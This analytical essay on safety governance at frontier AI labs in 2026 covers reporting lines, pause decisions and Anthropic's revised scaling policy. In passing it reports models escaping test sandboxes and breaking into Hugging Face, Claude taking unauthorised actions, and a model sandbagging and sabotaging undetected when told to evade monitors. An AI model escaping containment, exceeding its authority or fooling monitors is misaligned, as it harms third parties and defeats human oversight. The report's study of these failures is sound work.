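*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the July changes, objects that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. A tester's objection therefore has to go through two executives responsible for building models before it reaches Altman. Glaese also has to represent both sides of the argument. Judging by Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates, this can weaken the search for bad news. Glaese's background in alignment may reduce this danger, but a successor might not share it.

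If faster releases make safety harder to coordinate, as Chen argued, OpenAI could also respond by slowing the releases. In the passages Wired published, Chen took the pace as given and changed the safety organisation to suit it. Absorption would look like this from inside, although a manager who sincerely wanted both goals might do the same in a race.

OpenAI put both alignment research and the final assessment of models under Glaese, though it could have left the assessment to someone outside research. This made the board's committee the main check on research executives.

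### The board, the owners and the missing word

When the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff pressure soon forced them to reinstate him.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. People often describe the crisis as a defeat for safety. Fortune calls the board "safety-focused" and recounts that Altman had earlier reproached a director, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Given WilmerHale's conclusion, the crisis is poor evidence about safety decisions, but it did show that directors can have a formal power and be unable to use it when their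 own staff oppose them. Many employees also held shares, which is an important point in the argument about amoral drift.

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Superalignment ended. Obsolete reports that its first members included Altman and several of the managers whose work it would review. In September, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman left the committee. OpenAI also gave it authority to delay releases. This power is narrower than the power to remove a popular chief executive, but it may be easier to use because delaying one model threatens fewer people.

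In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the conditions under which the state would not oppose the change:

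- The committee would belong to the foundation, and could require safety measures up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds allowed it.
- Its chair could observe the company's board meetings but could not be a member of that board.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors had to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

This resembles the independent authority that investigators recommended to NASA after the loss of Columbia. It is less independent because nearly all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on staff to tell them what a model can do. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, citing confidentiality.

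OpenAI left the word "safely" out of the mission statement in its tax return for 2024. Earlier returns had described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 version was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University drew attention to the omission in The Conversation in February 2026.

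The change is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's charter had defined the mission in almost the same words since 2018 and a description on a tax form doesn't bind a release committee. But the Delaware conditions require directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so its wording matters more than it used to. The removal of the phrase about financial return is at least as revealing, since OpenAI had just replaced investors' limited returns with ordinary shares.

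### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A committee could not have prevented this by blocking a launch, because the models caused the harm during OpenAI's internal research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated experiments more strictly from the internet and from one another, at what it called "great cost and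 delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It later tested the safeguards that its customers' models had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it, so the experiments had run with less protection than the products. An economist might have predicted this, since customers notice when a product behaves badly, but people outside the company have no say in how it runs its experiments.

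In the new system, small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Nolan described an automatic pause if staff could not resolve such an alert within 30 minutes. In August, OpenAI itself had said only that those teams "are expected to pause the activity" unless they could show that it was a false alarm. The company may have tightened the rule between the two accounts. If not, it matters a lot what happens when the safety team wants to stop and the research team doesn't.

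OpenAI's response to the incident doesn't settle whether it holds both safety and capability as goals, because it also had selfish reasons to act. The victim was another technology company that could complain publicly, the incident embarrassed OpenAI shortly before a share sale, and insecure research systems put OpenAI's own property at risk. The airlines that sold suspect aircraft after a crash had selfish reasons too.

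### How OpenAI halted and released Astra

While still dealing with the break-in, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might be far better at hacking than any it had built before. OpenAI's framework rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

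OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms the August halt at first hand, and both Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported it. It was a partial halt. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and let the rest continue. The main events took four weeks:

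- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to Axios, it had voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.
- **18 August:** A significant number of Astra experiments were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, which was for future versions of Astra.
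- **1 September:** It confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- **3 September:** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

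OpenAI based its case for release on tests of two dangers: criminals misusing the model and the model acting against instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. To test the second danger, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks like those in the July test and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

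These are large improvements, but a persistent attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring to the model's own refusals, so the 59% figure overstates the danger. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why the company did not rely on refusals alone. The perfect score on the planted opportunities is reassuring about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it is weaker evidence about situations that researchers have not thought of.

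The company also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. It admitted that this would hinder some agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. Approved customers may be willing to pay for abilities that others can't use, so the restriction could serve both goals.

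It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up, because it had not announced a release date before the halt and outsiders can't measure the delay. The model still came out within a month. If the company had found the safeguards inadequate in September and held Astra back for half a year, the evidence for a real power to stop would be much stronger. Still, OpenAI interrupted work on its best model while rivals continued, because of a threshold it had published long before knowing which model would reach it.

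### The five signs at OpenAI

Of the five signs, reporting lines are the most consistent with absorption. Everyone between the head of safety and Altman is responsible for producing new models, and the only way to bypass them is to go to part-time directors. But OpenAI closed its earlier safety teams even though they had better access to its leaders, so the new reporting lines may matter less than they appear to.

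The Astra halt is the best evidence that safety can still prevail over capability in an important decision. The evidence is limited because OpenAI's announcements don't name the person or committee that ordered the halt or approved the release. If Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could have insisted on the halt, the company has integrated its safety work successfully. If Altman chose to halt while the break-in was still in the news, his decision shows only that he was willing to stop that month.

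OpenAI can also change the rule behind the halt. In April 2025 a new version of the Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The new version also dropped a promise to test versions of a model given extra training in dangerous subjects, which the former employee Steven Adler criticised as "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), which it says will extend the safeguards to more of the training process. If the next version keeps the duty to stop work at the Critical level, that will count in favour of integration, because OpenAI now knows what it gives up by stopping.

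Resources are harder to judge. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. This figure can't be compared with the 2023 pledge of a fifth of the company's computing power. If the monitored activity used a tenth of OpenAI's chips, for example, monitoring would take about 2% of the total. Monitoring also differs from the open-ended research Superalignment was meant to do. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but doesn't say what share of its resources that research gets.

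In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI rejected the criticism and said its practices were still rigorous. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The 2026 break-in resulted from weak isolation and incomplete monitoring during research. Nobody has shown that it was connected to shorter tests before release, so it does not yet count as evidence of a vicious cycle.

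OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at refusing dangerous requests, resisting hidden instructions on web pages and staying within its authority. Businesses want all of these qualities in a model that works on their computers. But Astra was worse than Sol on monitorability, which is how easily people can detect misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

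So the safety measure with the least direct value to customers got worse, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Absorption would produce this pattern, but there are also innocent explanations. A more capable model may simply be better at controlling what it writes, and Astra broke security rules less often overall. OpenAI also published the bad result, which a company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to leave out. More importantly, the safety overview gives no limit on how far monitorability can fall before it blocks a release. OpenAI also hasn't said whether safety staff lose part of a bonus when a launch slips, or gain from finding a reason to delay it.

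The last sign is whether an arrangement survives a change of leader, and OpenAI's teams mostly have not. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed when their leaders left, and Preparedness has had three heads, with a long gap between two of them. Altman has led the company almost continuously since before the first of these teams existed, so nobody knows which arrangements a successor would keep.

The framework has done better than the teams. It outlasted all three heads of preparedness, and OpenAI acted on the framework's Critical threshold about a week after the date the Financial Times gives for the end of the team. This supports OpenAI's claim that the work continued elsewhere in the company. It also suggests that a published threshold can protect safety work better than a separate team can, at least for dangers defined in advance. Monitorability had no such threshold, and its decline did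 not delay the launch.

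## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: other arrangements compared

OpenAI kept a written threshold for stopping work while forming and disbanding safety teams. In 2026 Anthropic did almost the opposite, moving more people into safety work but withdrawing its promise to pause. It then delayed its next model anyway. Google DeepMind relies on review councils, Meta has disbanded two teams that watched for harm, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, rejects the idea of a safety department.

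### Anthropic's founding argument

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic on the argument that safety researchers need frontier models, so a careful company has to build some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls this a "middle way". He argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian governments and that building it too fast would be reckless.

The argument also depends on Anthropic changing what its rivals do. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, which could mislead rivals about what attracts recruits.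 The effect is also limited to practices that applicants can see from outside, such as published research, and few applicants would know how many tests a lab skipped before a launch.

A company that believes this argument can count almost any gain in capability as a gain for safety, because a stronger model means better research and more influence. Absorption would then be hard to notice, even for employees. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't tell when a chief executive's beliefs have changed. They need a rule they can check, which Anthropic had for more than two years.

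### A rule that tied safeguards to capability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready.

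The rule seems to have changed what people worked on. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which the company needed to meet the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account of its success, but it fits the multitask model well. Once nobody could launch a model without the classifiers, building them became part of the launch, and engineers no longer had to choose between safety work and launch work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 imitators in all.

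Anthropic could also rewrite the rule whenever it liked. In the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote to the security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new wording extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision. That may be fair, since a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop, but a company that eases a requirement just as it takes effect will look as if it couldn't meet the original.

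The policy also had an escape clause from the beginning. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, although many readers took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

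### The officer and the Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the job from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder has far more influence than most heads of safety. But a chief science officer is also responsible for the models' progress, and a founder's shares lose value if launches slip. The job therefore has the same conflict as OpenAI's combined post for research and safety.

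Other people can check the officer's work. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and in early 2026 Anthropic added a way for them to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also shares unredacted versions of its risk reports with staff who have ordinary security clearance, so colleagues who know the model could notice if a report played down a danger.

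These procedures have publicly revealed only small faults. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not need to rush. Rushed tests are a problem, but a longer interval also gives developers more time to build on a model before anyone tests it again.

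Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's mission from its shareholders. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. But the original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, so its independence depends partly on the shareholders.

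Choosing directors is a blunt way to influence one release. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman showed how hard it is to use such a power against a popular chief executive. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trustees have had some more practical powers. They can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger rivals already create, the board and the trustees must both approve the risk report. A company in a race is more likely to misuse that argument than any other, and the requirement for both approvals is the closest thing Anthropic has to an independent veto.

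### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The company no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change. Existing protections stayed in place, but several stronger ones, including security good enough to stop most government hackers, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would adopt them if its rivals did or if it had a clear lead.

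The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies end.

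The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to economic competition, whereas Anthropic had hoped they would respond once models reached worrying thresholds. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND had judged its strictest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, "currently not possible", and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

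Anthropic's old policy seemed to require a pause if the company couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous or couldn't protect it. Those situations are therefore awkward grounds for dropping the promise to pause. The case for dropping it depends on Anthropic's belief that, if it paused, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning combines the prisoner's dilemma with Anthropic's founding argument.

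Anthropic also thought the old rule gave it an incentive to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. The company had come close to this problem two weeks earlier, on 10 February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its next threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the duty to write a detailed case that the risks were under control.

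A rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks, so it can't have been a reaction to that one decision. Anthropic had also promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the decision. Still, the sequence shows how a rule can lose its force without anyone breaking it. Anthropic interpreted the threshold narrowly while it applied and dropped it soon afterwards.

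Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first but later came round to it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and actually stop, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected the company to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives the company credit for admitting the change, but describes what is left as "we will make reasonable-to-us arguments".

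Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let the trustees decide when the escape clause applied. The trustees now have part of that role because they approve some risk reports, but they review an argument for going ahead, and the company no longer has a default duty to stop.

In place of that duty, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades its own progress. Williams and Freund value the reports because they cover some models used only inside the company and explain why the company went ahead. They also suggest commitments Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. A minimum would be especially useful for detecting absorption, because a lab that cut safety work below the minimum to serve a product would have to disclose it.

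### From August to November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the policy saying that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Over the following months it paused several times, after first insisting that it didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic maintained its safety measures were solid enough to continue without slowing down. Days later OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra.

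Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorised actions and that the company had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing".

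Amodei also changed his position, writing in September that events since the summer had convinced him that the whole field had to slow down. Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By late November the evaluators included the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. They had what the company called "employee-like access". They can see much more than a reader of risk reports can, but that access doesn't give them the authority to stop anything.

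On 30 November Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks and the pause in general releases. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Customers and most reporters would not have noticed if the company had let its staff use the model freely, because no launch was involved. The restriction is a small sign that safety can take priority even when there is little publicity to gain.

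The staff transfers were also a bigger commitment than before. The engineers who moved in the summer could return once they met the criteria, but Nolan reports that the dozens of technical staff Anthropic had moved by November would stay in safety work indefinitely. Most of them, he reports, came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Capability work loses a lot when people with those skills leave it.

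The 42-day training delay probably slowed progress in capabilities by less than 42 days. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It points out that Anthropic continued its research during the delay. Researchers should therefore have better methods when the training run starts in January, and they can recover much of the lost time.

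The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it throughout the period of rapid progress. The same forecasters estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay grows because each model helps to build the next, so every generation starts later. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters expect would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain.

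The estimate covers only one purpose of the training delay. If the six weeks prevent a theft of the model's weights or expose a fault in its training, they could be well worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive in the same month as before. But losing only a few days of progress is a small sacrifice. The pause in general release may have cost more, depending on how much Anthropic can earn from the selected partners who get its models first.

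Nobody outside Amodei's circle is known to have forced any of these measures. Anthropic was more cautious in November than in February, when it gave up its main formal commitment. This could be leadership integration working as O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, or equally a cautious phase that ends when the memory of the summer fades.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 19 November Anthropic began trading on the stock market. It raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The day before, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it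 "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The charge of racing is hard to dispute, because Amodei says Anthropic has the most influence when it is in the lead. The word "quietly" is less fair, because the company announced the February rewrite publicly and included a long list of what had not worked, though few people outside the field would have noticed the footnote about insiders.

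Some of the signatories would disagree about what a safe company is. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that wants AI development to stop, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who champions faster progress. A few have ties to rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. These ties don't make the criticism wrong. The organisers say they singled Anthropic out because it presents itself as a safety company, so the statement is mainly about the gap between Anthropic's image and its conduct, and it doesn't compare Anthropic with the other labs.

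Oliver Hart, who coined the term "amoral drift" with Zingales, also signed. The listing gives reason to worry about such drift, because anyone can now buy the shares in the hope that the price will rise. Before it, Anthropic's owners were mostly founders, staff and large investors who had chosen the company knowing its mission. The first evidence does not fit a simple version of the theory, since the shares rose when Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have thought that an accident would be worse for the company than a six-week delay, or doubted that the delay would do it much harm.

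In an essay published 12 days after the statement, Amodei answers part of the charge by proposing a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, the development the signatories fear most. Nolan presents the waiting period as a response to such concerns. On the broader accusation, Amodei admits "many mistakes" but believes the company's record supports its strategy, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Lifland's group welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but would still prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to agree on an international slowdown with China.

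### Google DeepMind's councils

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with another Google research group in 2023. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, partly so that a single company would not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders therefore manage its research, but Google's executives control the products and can overrule the lab.

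Google DeepMind described its safety arrangements in April 2025. Separate research teams work on alignment and on testing for dangerous abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads an AGI Safety Council that analyses extreme risks and recommends safety measures. A Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chairs, reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles.

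The company's Frontier Safety Framework serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's policy. Researchers test models for "critical capability levels", such as giving serious help to someone planning a cyberattack. An early warning triggers a response plan, which can pause deployment or development. Under the February 2025 version, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the plan. The framework names the two councils and a Google compliance council as examples. On paper, a council can hold up a release, but Google chooses which body decides, and the framework does not specify what happens if a council and a senior executive disagree.

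Google DeepMind has a testing practice worth copying. According to its technical report on Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, people outside the development team run a separate set of tests to inform release decisions. They tell the developers the main findings but keep the test questions secret, so the developers can't train a model to pass them. Anthropic's blackmail research showed how easily a model can be trained to pass a known test. Secret tests also give the lab some of the benefit of structural separation without separating alignment researchers from the developers they have to work with every day.

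A good internal test doesn't help the public if the lab delays publishing the results. In spring 2025, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before Google published a safety summary for it. Google called the early version experimental.

Most council members are also responsible for the lab's success, a dual role like that of the Atomic Energy Commission's commissioners. Legg, a founder with a long interest in the dangers of AI, may well object when necessary, but a successor might not. If a council ever refused a model, Google would have little reason to announce it.

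### Meta and xAI

Meta has broken up two teams that were supposed to anticipate harm. In 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen engineers and ethicists who examined possible damage from its products. A spokesperson said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said they would still support responsible development across the company, and that the move would help it "scale".

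OpenAI made much the same argument for its own reorganisation in 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the work continued, because Meta did not publish where the staff spent their time afterwards.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets written rules for cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons risks. If a model reaches "high" risk, Meta will not release it until it has reduced the danger, and if the risk is "critical", it will stop development. Senior managers make the final judgement, with advice from researchers inside and outside the company. That judgement matters more at Meta than at most labs because Meta has often published its models' weights, and a mistake with published weights is permanent.

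Meta also began using software for more of its checks on new product features. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews for privacy risks and other harms. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said people would still handle new and complicated cases. But product teams supply the answers, so they largely control which cases look complicated.

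xAI had a small safety team, but the company's founder distrusted much of the work the team was meant to do. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. Its final risk framework, issued that August, included a condition that a model could be released only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure, a threshold so lenient that it would rarely delay a launch.

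In January 2026 users of Musk's social network X got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children. The company restricted the feature only after an international outcry. CNN reported that several members of the safety team had left in the preceding weeks, including the head of product safety. In February, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. Another thought Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

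Musk replied that safety was everybody's job at xAI, and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, since NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's wing and changed nothing. His alternative is pure contextual ambidexterity, which can work where engineers suffer for their own mistakes, as they do at a rocket company when a rocket is lost. But the women in Grok's images were not xAI's customers, and no engineer at the company lost anything by leaving the feature on until the outcry began.

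### The five signs at four labs

| Sign | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | In 2024 the chief science officer took charge of the safety policy; trustees get regular briefings | Two councils under senior figures in the lab (2025) | Former safety team mostly inside product groups since 2023 | No separate department, on principle (2026) |
| Power to stop | Chief executive has used it; board and Trust must approve some risk reports | A council can hold up a model on paper; Google has the last word | Senior managers, under a written rule | Probably Musk |
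| People and computing power | More than 100 staff moving to safety, after dozens before; share of computing power unclear | Permanent safety research teams; share unclear | Two teams broken up; share unclear | Small team that had lost several members by early 2026 |
| Measures and rewards | Public goals that the company grades itself; effect on pay unclear | Separate testers with secret questions; effect on pay unclear | Defined risk levels; effect on pay unclear | Published limits, one of them very lenient; effect on pay unclear |
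| Survival of a change of leader | Untested; the promise to pause ended under its founder | Untested | Untested; both teams ended under the founder | Untested |

The labs differ more in the row on power to stop than in the row on reporting lines, but only Anthropic has clearly used that power to its own disadvantage. The row on rewards has the least information because none of these labs has made clear whether a safety researcher gains or loses when a launch is delayed.

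As the last row shows, none of the four labs has changed leaders since it began building frontier models, so their arrangements haven't faced that test. Yet Anthropic's promise and both of Meta's teams disappeared. An arrangement may be more likely to end because its current leader changes course than because a new one arrives, and a rule that the leader can rewrite doesn't protect against either.

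### What so few labs can show

The table is weak evidence that any particular design works best, because it covers only five labs, including OpenAI, and a pattern among five can easily be an accident. Suppose a researcher decides that two of the five are the safest, then looks for a feature that only those two share. There are ten ways to pick two labs from five, so any feature that exactly two labs have would match by luck one time in ten. If the researcher tries five such features, all unrelated, the chance that at least one matches is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

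Following one lab over time raises a different problem, because many things change at once. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, strengthened its Trust, dealt with unauthorised actions by its own models, let in outside evaluators and sold shares to the public. Any of these might explain why it was more cautious in November than in August. Its rivals were changing too, and OpenAI's halt in August may have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down in November.

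Differences in disclosure distort the comparison further, because the labs that publish most will also supply most of the evidence against themselves. Anthropic told the public that some of its tests were three days late. A lab that never checked, or never said, would have a cleaner public record. Much of what outsiders know about xAI comes from people who left, and they may be unusually critical.

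The failures the labs had in common may be more informative than their differences. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some of them broke into real systems. Because these companies had very different safety arrangements, the shared failure suggests a common cause, such as similar training methods or haste, that none of the arrangements was enough to remove. But nobody can say whether some arrangements made escapes rarer without knowing how many tests each lab ran.

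Single cases can still rule out some sweeping claims. Anthropic's classifiers count against the idea that voluntary rules never change what a lab does, and its November delay counts against the idea that labs never pause unless they have a duty to. Amodei has said the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence if a rival had just released a more capable model. Keeping the 14-day wait would also be stronger evidence if the model being held back could greatly speed up Anthropic's own research.

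## What staff and outside assessors report

Most of the public evidence about safety inside frontier labs comes from the labs themselves. Employees and outside assessors can check some of it. Employees know which of their own warnings managers ignored, but may know little about other teams. Assessors can judge many companies by the same standard, but they rely mostly on what the companies publish.

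### Staff who argue for a second goal

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with people whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development at technology companies. Their companies organised work around product launches and rewarded measurable results, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that these staff relied on to do their work. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

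Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Employers commonly acted only when the media or regulators pushed them, and some work went undone because nobody was sure whose job it was.

Both studies fit the multitask model, in which staff neglect whatever their employer can't easily measure. They also suggest that if a safety team's influence depends on a few sympathetic managers, a reorganisation can weaken the team without cutting its budget. But people hired to promote a goal will often think it gets too little attention, and product managers might describe the same disputes differently. The interviews were about problems such as biased algorithms, which are more familiar to most companies than catastrophic risk.

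### How a company can value a goal and obstruct it

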